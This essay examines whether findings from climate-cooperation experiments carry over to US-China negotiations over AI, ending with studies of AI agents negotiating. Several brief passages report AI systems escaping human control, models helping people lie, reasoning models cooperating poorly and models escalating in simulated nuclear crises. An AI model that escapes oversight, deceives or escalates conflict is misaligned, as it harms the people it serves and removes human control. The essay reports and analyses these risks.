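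Delegates for the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia cast 11 of the 12 votes against individual commitments. Some wanted to make the point that climate policy harmed their country. In the other committees, the delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia, and less often the United States, offered their support in return for a lower carbon price, and they often succeeded. Players in the laboratory could lower the uniform commitment by making a low proposal, but they could not bargain by threatening to vote against it.

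Two details of the design probably helped the uniform price. First, the delegates negotiating it knew that it would come with a border tax, which gave fossil fuel exporters a reason to join. The other committee had no such tax, so the tax may explain some of the extra support, although Hofmann and colleagues write that the committees differed in only one respect. Second, the design assumed that emissions would grow by 40% in countries that stayed out. Had those emissions stayed constant, the 15-point gap would have been about five points smaller, if every country had the same weight.

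Most of the national pledges for individual commitments were close to those the real countries had made under the Paris Agreement. Hofmann and colleagues see this as a sign that the delegates took their roles seriously, which seems right. But the delegates had researched their countries' positions and may have copied the pledges. They had no real precedent to copy for a uniform price, so the match is weak evidence of how governments would behave under one.

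The conferences differed from the laboratory in the task, the role, the number of parties, the voting rule and the form of communication, so if the ranking had reversed, nobody could have said which change was responsible. The ranking stayed the same, so the laboratory result probably doesn't depend on anonymous players or an abstract game. The experiment can't show whether it depends on the players being students, or on their having neither a country's money nor a career at stake.

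### Do people act outside the game as they do in it?

Another kind of test checks whether people who cooperate in a game also cooperate in real life. *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action* (Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 43 students and 92 other people in Heidelberg. Participants first received 10 euros and could give any part of it to reduce real carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers used the donations to buy emission permits and take them off the market. Participants then played ten different public goods games, with no feedback between games.

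On average, people gave 27% of their money to the climate and 34% in the games. But people who gave more to the climate did not reliably give more in the games. In the standard game, with three players and a return of 0.4, the correlation was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

Real climate action involves far more people than a laboratory game, and each contributor gets back far less. Goeschl and colleagues therefore included games with 12 or 15 players and low returns. The table shows the correlation between contributions in the game and climate giving for four of the ten games. Players earned 20 cents for each token they kept.

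| Players | Return to the giver | Return to each other player | Students | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 cents | 8 cents | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 12 or 15 | 2 cents | 2 cents | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 15 | 3 cents | 2 cents | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 12 or 15 | 2 cents | 3 cents | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Contributions in the game were more closely correlated with climate giving in some of the games that resembled the real problem, mainly among students. Even at the highest correlation, 0.37, a student's contribution accounts for only about 14% of the variation in climate giving. With a large group and a low return, the correlation was hardly higher than in the standard game when everybody received the same return. The difference between students (0.37) and others (0.11) is also uncertain, because with samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap like this about one time in seven.

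Part of the students' consistency came from those who gave nothing in either setting. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.37 to 0.23. Students also gave less than the other participants in both settings, so experiments with students may make the public look more selfish than it is.

In a later experiment, *Revisiting ‘Growth and Inequality in Public Good Provision’* (Roggenkamp, 2024) found no correlation between contributions in a repeated public goods game and charitable giving, either among students or in the general population. FORRT's *Growth and inequality in public good provision*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the result as a failure. The failure concerns the link between the game and giving outside it, since Roggenkamp did reproduce some of the original findings about the game itself.

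Such correlations test whether a person's level of cooperation carries over, but they give little evidence about treatment effects. One person might give 2 euros in a game and 8 to the climate, while another gives 8 and 2. If both give 2 euros more in each setting after learning that others have contributed, the effect carries over perfectly, even though neither person's generosity in the game predicts their climate giving. Goeschl and colleagues acknowledge that treatment effects may transfer, but argue that nobody should assume this without knowing what causes the effects. Their participants were also giving away a few euros of their own, which is very different from negotiating national targets.

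### What the games leave out

The Heidelberg results suggest that a game should resemble the problem it represents. Martin and colleagues examined how well this works in practice in a review of 165 studies on collective climate action. Most used only students, though 38 included members of the general public.

The lack of communication is probably the mismatch that matters most for diplomacy. Only 17 of the 158 studies that ran a game let players communicate, mostly through pledges or other formal signals, whereas negotiators spend most of their time talking. The Australian players who exchanged proposals and pledges and the Model UN delegates are therefore exceptions. Nearly all the games also began with no existing level of cooperation. Countries start from existing policies and years of kept and broken promises, which affect what they expect of one another.

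Martin and colleagues describe several other differences. Players usually cooperate by putting money into an account, while protecting the climate often means not doing something profitable. Cooperating usually earns the players more money, and only 35 studies had any real effect on the climate. Players know exactly what each choice costs, and they all contribute in the same way. In real negotiations, one country might close coal plants while another protects forests, and each may doubt that the other is doing its share.

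Researchers often don't know which of these differences matter. Martin and colleagues found no study that compared neutral and climate-related descriptions of the same game, or versions of the game with and without a real benefit for the climate. Either comparison would be fairly cheap to run with students.

Martin and colleagues suggest asking whether a game has the same basic incentives and information as the real problem. They conclude that collective-risk games "map well onto treaty negotiations". This is reasonable for incentives, because countries may also lose a great deal if together they do too little. It is less convincing for information, because players in most of these games know the target exactly and countries do not.

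### Would professionals be better subjects?

Replacing the students with professionals seems the obvious way to test transfer. Fréchette looked at groups ranging from children and the elderly to professionals, and concluded that a change in the rules usually moves behaviour in the same direction in all of them. Almost all the differences between groups are in amounts. In one experiment he describes, non-students gave more than students in a public goods game, but contributions fell at a similar rate in both groups as they repeated the game. By the tenth round, the difference in contributions was no longer significant.

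This is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank two rules, but few of the comparisons involve diplomacy. In an earlier survey, Fréchette found only 13 papers that tested economic theories on both students and professionals with standard laboratory methods. An early example compared nine students with nine wool buyers in an auction. Such early studies used unusual incentives, so payment rather than experience could explain any differences between the groups.

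According to Fréchette, professionals also sometimes behave as though they were at work even when the experiment has different rules. A negotiator might reject a good final offer out of habit, because an opening offer in real talks is never final. Researchers would learn something about negotiators, but the experiment would be a poor test of the rule they wanted to study.

Experience seems to help most when the game closely resembles the job. In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers play a game structured like a penalty kick, where the best strategy is to choose unpredictably between two options. The footballers came very close to that strategy, while college students did not. Fréchette argues that nurses provide a public good for a living but are paid for it, so they are not experts at public goods games. Climate negotiators are likewise not experts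 at dividing tokens between two accounts, as players do in those games.

Experiments with students are also easier to repeat. Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, so other researchers can seldom rerun an experiment with them. Repetition is useful because small details can greatly affect the results. Fréchette mentions an experiment on wages and effort in which players behaved much less generously after researchers added a simple payoff table to the instructions. This suggests that some of the generosity in earlier versions came from misunderstanding. Researchers might never have noticed this if they had run the experiment only once, with a few dozen officials.

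A good comparison also needs many participants. To find out whether a rule affects officials differently from students, researchers must run both versions of the experiment with both groups and compare the two effects. To estimate that difference as precisely as the effect in a single group, they need about four times as many people in total. The Model UN experiment had 12 committees, and its result was uncertain. Estimating the difference with the same precision would have required 48 committees, half of them made up of officials.

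### Advice or proof of concept?

Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that people in a laboratory may behave unusually well because experimenters are watching them and because the situation brings particular moral norms to mind. If so, experiments could overstate how much parties to a treaty will cooperate. Goeschl and colleagues point out that such objections matter more for experiments meant to guide policy than for those that only test a theory. They found researchers using results from public goods games to recommend redistribution in climate policy or fairness in climate negotiations.

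In response to critics, Judd Kessler and Lise Vesterlund say they think the emphasis on exact amounts is misleading and that it is more useful to ask whether the direction of an effect carries over. Schmidt and Ockenfels call their experiment a "proof of concept" because it shows that a uniform commitment can work, but they caution that real negotiators would not automatically cooperate more if they adopted one.

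That is a fair defence of the experiment, because a rule that failed even among four students with three minutes to negotiate would be hard to defend. But Schmidt and Ockenfels also suggest that countries should consider negotiating a uniform carbon price. This advice needs more than a proof of concept, because it assumes that nothing in real negotiations cancels the effect. They point out one thing that might, which is that the least ambitious participant decides for everyone under their rule. This becomes more dangerous as the number of participants grows. If each has a 2% chance of insisting on a commitment close to zero, a group of four has a 92% chance of containing no such participant, but a group of 192 has only a 2% chance.

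They therefore suggest starting with a small club of major economies and adding other countries later. The Model UN experiment offers some support for a more flexible rule, since five votes were enough and opponents could stay out. But it had only ten parties, and its delegates often preferred a low price with Russia and Saudi Arabia taking part to a higher one without them.

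## Which findings carry over to states bargaining over AI?

Officials who negotiate over AI resemble the representatives, teams and professionals in these experiments, since they act for others, work in delegations and usually have long careers behind them. But each finding depends on conditions in the game, and AI talks meet only some of these. The finding that delegates give less when constituents are watching applies fairly well, while the finding that others make up for low contributors applies badly, because a country can't cancel out another's reckless AI development by being twice as careful.

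### Who negotiates, and for whom

The two most important parties are the United States and China, which The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes as the two main drivers of frontier AI. Trade officials have led their talks. China Daily's *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York* (2026) reports that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer there in September 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that this round of trade consultations had included the first dialogue on AI under that arrangement. The two sides also discussed tariff cuts, so either could in principle offer a concession on trade in return for one on AI.

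Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the White House to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would count. In November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

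The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

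The United Nations gives many more countries a voice. In July, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). New co-chairs are preparing a second one. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that they be guided by the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence and does not negotiate.

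Some negotiators at the UN represent far more constituents than the delegates in Korea, who had two each. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in negotiations on AI. Negotiators for the European Union also answer to several governments at once. The EU has had its own AI law, the AI Act, since 2024, but when it negotiates a treaty, the European Commission normally follows instructions that the member states have agreed among themselves.

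Companies are not parties to treaties, but they influence the talks and would have to carry out much of what governments agree. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council in September for shared rules on AI. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the presidents' meetings in Beijing and Washington. According to *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (Business Standard, 2026), he had an outsized role in shaping the White House's approach to China and AI. A company can therefore be a constituent, an adviser and the actor whose behaviour is at issue, and none of the experiments included anyone in that position.

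Leaders have often been less cooperative in public than their officials have been in talks. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Hours before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told other leaders there that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Voters and companies at home could hear these statements too.

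In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay for a more domestic audience, Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). It warns that advanced models show signs of escaping human constraints and could threaten human survival. It also criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the UN, and recommends cooperating first on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. jacquesthibs points out that the essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

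### Five findings and their conditions

All the findings in the table come from experiments, none of which studied negotiations between states over AI. The last column therefore separates what researchers observed from what one has to assume to apply it to those negotiations.

| Finding | Condition it depends on | Do AI talks meet it? | Evidence or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives contribute less than people who play for themselves | Acting for others makes people more competitive | Probably, though officials also answer to a leader who can overrule them | Weak evidence from students, inference for officials |
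| Constituents pull delegates towards the lowest offer | Delegates know what the least generous constituents want before they decide | Partly, because some of the talks are private | Evidence from one student experiment, inference for states |
| Others make up for low contributors | Contributions add up, and failure costs everyone a lot | Rarely for restraint, more often for money and expertise | Evidence that it happens in games, inference about AI |
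| Teams compete more than individuals | The parties meet only once | No, unless one side expects to win the race for good | Evidence from students, inference for delegations |
| Experienced bargainers reject unequal deals | They expect a fair offer, and refusing costs them little | The first part probably, the second only if they doubt the danger | Evidence from one American sample, inference for AI |

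The evidence that representatives contribute less is the weakest of the five, even before it is applied to governments. Representatives clearly gave less than individual players in Germany, but in Korea, when they had no audience, the gap could easily be due to chance. Bessent and He also differ from both groups because their presidents can replace them at any time and voters cannot. If they bargain hard, it may be because their presidents chose them for that, which would be closer to strategic delegation than to an effect of representing others.

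The Korean result on constituents is more useful. Delegates gave much less when their constituents were present, and their contributions followed the lower of the two suggestions more closely than the higher one. Business Standard reports that members of Congress who favour a hard line on China have renewed their push for stricter export controls, so American negotiators know what their least accommodating constituents want. Other constituents want more control of AI. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports growing alarm among Americans of both parties, but links it to the land, water and electricity that data centres use. People who object to a data centre do not necessarily want an agreement with China.

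The September talks may be an example of the Korean effect, but one episode can't establish that. Trump publicly wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Bessent had already proposed the incident channel to his Chinese counterpart. Perhaps officials can offer more when fewer constituents are watching. The channel may also have been too modest to conflict with Trump's position, or Trump may have wanted the agreement all along and preferred to sound tough.

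The idea that others will make up for a low contributor assumes that contributions add up to a shared total, which does not suit AI. In the six-player climate game, if one player gives nothing, the other five can still reach 120 euros by giving 24 each. Similarly, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so one country can cut more to make up for another that cuts less. But if the danger comes from a single badly controlled AI system, and one of six countries builds it, extra restraint by the other five cannot prevent the disaster.

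In a game version, each of the six players would have to give at least 20 euros, and one player's extra money could not make up for another's shortfall. A player who refuses to pay can't rely on the others to cover the gap, and with a 90% risk of loss keeps only 4 euros on average instead of 20, so extortion in its usual form stops working. This should encourage cooperation if everyone wants to avoid the loss, but it also lets a single mistaken or reckless player ruin the result for all.

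Some contributions to AI safety do add up, so a rich country can fund more safety research to make up for a poorer one funding less. Qing Yuan's essay calls for giving developing countries computing power and training. The experiments suggest that, for these contributions, some governments would contribute more than their share to keep others involved. A government can also demand a concession in another area in return for cooperating. According to Roytburg, looser controls on American chips were one of Xi's main requests in September. But the US Commerce Department restricted access further in November, so there is little sign that the United States is offering China this concession.

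In experiments, how teams behave depends heavily on whether the parties will meet again. Groups tend to be more competitive than individuals in one-off games, but in some repeated games teams have cooperated at least as well as individuals. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and are likely to have further contact, which resembles a repeated game. But Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". If officials on either side believe this, they may treat the next advance as the last round that counts, and a team that reasons well would then have less reason to protect the relationship.

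The experienced Americans who demanded more in the ultimatum game were playing against other elites, and senior negotiators usually face other elites too. But the players lost very little by refusing an offer, while a government could lose far more if an AI agreement fails, unless it soon gets a better offer. The finding is therefore a reason to take fairness seriously in AI talks, but we can't infer from it how unequal a deal has to be before a government rejects it.

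### When restraint helps a rival

AI differs from the climate game most in that a country which holds back may give an advantage to a competitor. Cutting emissions can also harm a country's industry, but a lead in AI might bring military power, control of a key technology and better protection against other people's AI. In the interview *Miailhe: If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* by Zhang Yong (2026), the AI policy expert Nicolas Miailhe argues that if one side chooses to remain unbound, other countries have little reason to slow down alone.

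A small, hypothetical change to the six-player game illustrates this. Suppose the risk of loss is 90%, the other five players will give 100 euros in total, and the group will succeed only if the sixth gives 20. As before, the sixth player keeps 20 euros for certain by giving 20, and 4 on average by giving nothing.

If a player received a private prize for giving nothing, and kept it even after a disaster, giving nothing would be worth 4 euros plus the prize. A prize above 16 euros would tempt a player who cares only about average earnings, although the other five would each have only 2 euros left on average.

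The prize can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose it is 18 euros, and the players who give nothing share it equally. A single holdout gets 22 euros on average, compared with 20 from cooperating, so each player has a reason to defect if the other five cooperate. But if all six give nothing, each gets 3 euros of the prize and has 7 in total.

In the ordinary version of the game, the group can still succeed when one player holds out. The other five can give 24 euros each and keep 16, which is better than the average of 13 they would get by joining the holdout. But the holdout then gets the prize and keeps the full 40 euros, so anyone who strongly dislikes having less than others may refuse. If success requires restraint from every player, the other five cannot make up for a holdout.

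The table gives the smallest prize that makes giving nothing as good on average as giving the decisive 20 euros. This prize depends on how likely the player thinks the disaster is and whether a disaster would destroy the prize too.

| Risk the player believes in | Prize survives a disaster | Prize is lost with everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 euros | 160 euros |
| 70% | 8 euros | about 27 euros |
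| 50% | 0 euros | 0 euros |

If the risk of disaster is 90%, a prize that a disaster would destroy has to be ten times as large as one that would survive it to have the same expected value. A government might expect to keep a lead in AI after a large cyberattack, or even gain from having better defences than its rival. But it would keep nothing if an AI system escaped control and killed everyone. Two governments that agree on the size of the risk may therefore behave differently if one is thinking of cyberattacks and the other of extinction.

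American officials have also argued that leading in AI reduces its dangers, a benefit that the simple prize leaves out. Trump said in September that winning the race would help to address AI's risks, and Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On this view, holding back may be riskier for a country than racing. The argument is stronger for attacks by a rival than for a system that its own developer can't control, since the leader would probably build such a system first.

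Companies' behaviour offers some evidence against the idea that no developer can risk slowing down. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. But a company may have slowed down when it had a comfortable lead or little to lose from delay. We would need to know how much it stood to gain from getting ahead before drawing conclusions about cases where the gain is larger.

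The agreements the United States and China have announced seem to involve fairly small prizes. Warning a rival about an incident may reveal something embarrassing, but neither side has to stop building better models. Keeping humans involved in military decisions could matter more, because a fully automated force may react faster. Amodei recommends starting with easier agreements, as does Qing Yuan's essay. Such agreements may help officials learn whom they can trust, but a player who resists a prize of 5 euros might not resist one of 20.

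### Few players, disputed risks and hidden violations

Coordination should be easier between two leading countries than in a group of six or 18, because each side knows whose behaviour matters and neither can hide among many partners. A stubborn player also has less room to exploit the other. Suppose two players have 40 euros each, need to contribute 40 in total, and face a 90% risk of losing whatever they keep if they fall short. If one gives nothing, the other would have to give everything to reach the target, and so does better to keep the money and risk losing it.

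Players might still accept a smaller shortfall. Compared with giving nothing, an equal deal earns each player an extra 16 euros on average, or 32 together. If one gives 14 and the other 26, the first gains 26 − 4 = 22 euros and the second gains 14 − 4 = 10, or about 31% of the total. The average elite participant demanded roughly that share in the ultimatum game. The average student, who demanded 25%, would have accepted a deal of 12 and 28. If people apply the same standard in both games, experience would make a deal only slightly harder to reach.

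But neither side is a single player. A student representative's choice automatically used the constituents' money, while a minister can sign an agreement that companies then try to avoid. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies disagree about the risks, the safeguards and who should set them. The experiment by Hamman and colleagues is a warning, because members gave very little when they could opt out of the allocator's decision and had not talked first.

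People also disagree about whether there is a serious danger at all. The UN's scientific panel says that clear evidence may arrive too late for policymakers to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, warned that science can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Trump said in September that people were raising concerns about "things that won't happen".

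The experiments on uncertain targets cover only part of this problem. Students in Australia did not know how much they had to contribute, but they all knew that missing the target would cost them 90% of their remaining money. In AI talks, one side may believe the risk is 90% while the other believes it is 50%. The sceptical side then gains nothing on average by cooperating, even without a prize, and may refuse for reasons other than selfishness.

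Scientific evidence might bring these beliefs closer together, although the climate negotiators in Paris shifted their beliefs only part of the way towards the forecasts they saw. Some may have had good reasons, but the result still suggests that a report by the UN panel will not by itself produce a shared view of the risk.

In most of the games, players saw exactly what everyone else had given, but a government can't easily see what a rival's laboratories are training. The agreement on military AI would be especially hard to check because, from outside, an attack that an officer approved after real thought looks much like one approved automatically. Even Amodei, whose company wants an agreement, has called for ways to verify governments' commitments.

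The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of the effect. In the earlier example, cooperation was worthwhile if the chance of another round was at least 50%. If the partner notices only half of all defections, that chance must be at least 67%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that talks continue, but a 30% chance that one side wins the race before the next round. The chance of another meaningful round is then 56%, which is high enough for cooperation with perfect monitoring but too low if monitoring misses half of all violations. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why good verification matters more when states believe one side could win decisively.

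The carbon price experiment suggests the same. Investment fell sharply when nobody enforced the uniform commitment, even though people could still see whether the others had kept their word. Agreements that are both unenforced and hard to observe might do worse, but this is an inference that the experiment did not test.

### Exercises with officials and experts

Some exercises have asked people to act out AI races or crises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants lead governments and companies that develop AI. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to make them robust, and races tended to make the situation less stable.

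These sessions are closer to AI diplomacy than dividing tokens between two accounts is. But the conclusions come from the organisers' experience of running them, without a comparison between groups that played under different rules. The organisers also had to decide in advance how dangerous advanced AI would be in the scenario. If they assumed that a race could end in disaster, a disaster in a session is not independent evidence that a real race would end that way. The sessions are more useful for finding problems that negotiators may overlook than for estimating how often real agreements would fail.

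*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts, working in teams, with those of language models in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The teams and models broadly agreed on the overall response but differed significantly in which actions they chose. The experts' background makes them more relevant to an AI crisis than ordinary students would be. However, responding to a military incident is different from negotiating limits on AI, and national security experts may not be serving officials.

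The participants in both exercises were more relevant than students. But neither exercise tested whether officials negotiate a better AI agreement under one procedure than another, so the results provide little evidence about treatment effects.

### Software as the representative

A government could also let software prepare its offers or conduct part of a negotiation. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues let people delegate to programs that played a collective-risk game for them. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when their members delegated. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and programs. Participants also wrongly expected the programs to contribute less than people.

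The researchers suggest that the programs acted as a commitment. A person who decides in every round may react angrily to a low contribution or be tempted to keep money near the end, while a program follows the plan its owner chose at the start. This is the opposite of the German result, but the representatives there were people who could change their minds.

A commitment can also make extortion easier. Suppose a player in the six-player game openly delegates to a program that will never give anything and that nobody can change. The other five then know that waiting is pointless and do best to make up the difference. But if three players do this, the other three can't rescue the group without giving everything they have. Governments that rush to commit first could therefore fail even though each program does exactly what its owner intended. However, states can normally rewrite their software,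 so their opponents may not believe the commitment.

Language models differ from these simple programs because people can give them broad goals and leave the methods open. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) shows one danger of this. Participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with 12% to 16% of those who told a machine how much to favour profit over accuracy. Delegating let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves. A negotiator who instructs an AI agent to get the best possible terms may feel similarly detached from how it does so, but this is an inference, since reporting a die roll involves no opponent or bargaining.

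Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues studied bargaining directly in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). They held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another well over 100,000 times. Warmer agents reached agreement more often, but got a smaller share of a deal's value than more dominant agents did. A government choosing instructions for an agent would face much the same trade-off as voters choosing a representative, because a tougher agent may get better terms if it reaches a deal but may be less likely to reach one.

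Better reasoning does not necessarily make AI agents more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), language models played a repeated public goods game in which they could join an institution with sanctions. Some conventional models cooperated at a high level, but models trained to reason through problems struggled to do so. There is a similar concern about teams, which may give less than individuals when they see their own interest more clearly. Much more capable models have since replaced the reasoning models in the study, so it is a poor guide to what a current system would do.

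In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. A government that relied on such a model to represent it in an AI crisis might find it hard to end a confrontation. But Payne's models had no constituents, faced no real losses and had not gone through the tests a government would presumably require. Their behaviour also depends on their training and instructions, which a government can change much faster than an experienced diplomat's habits.
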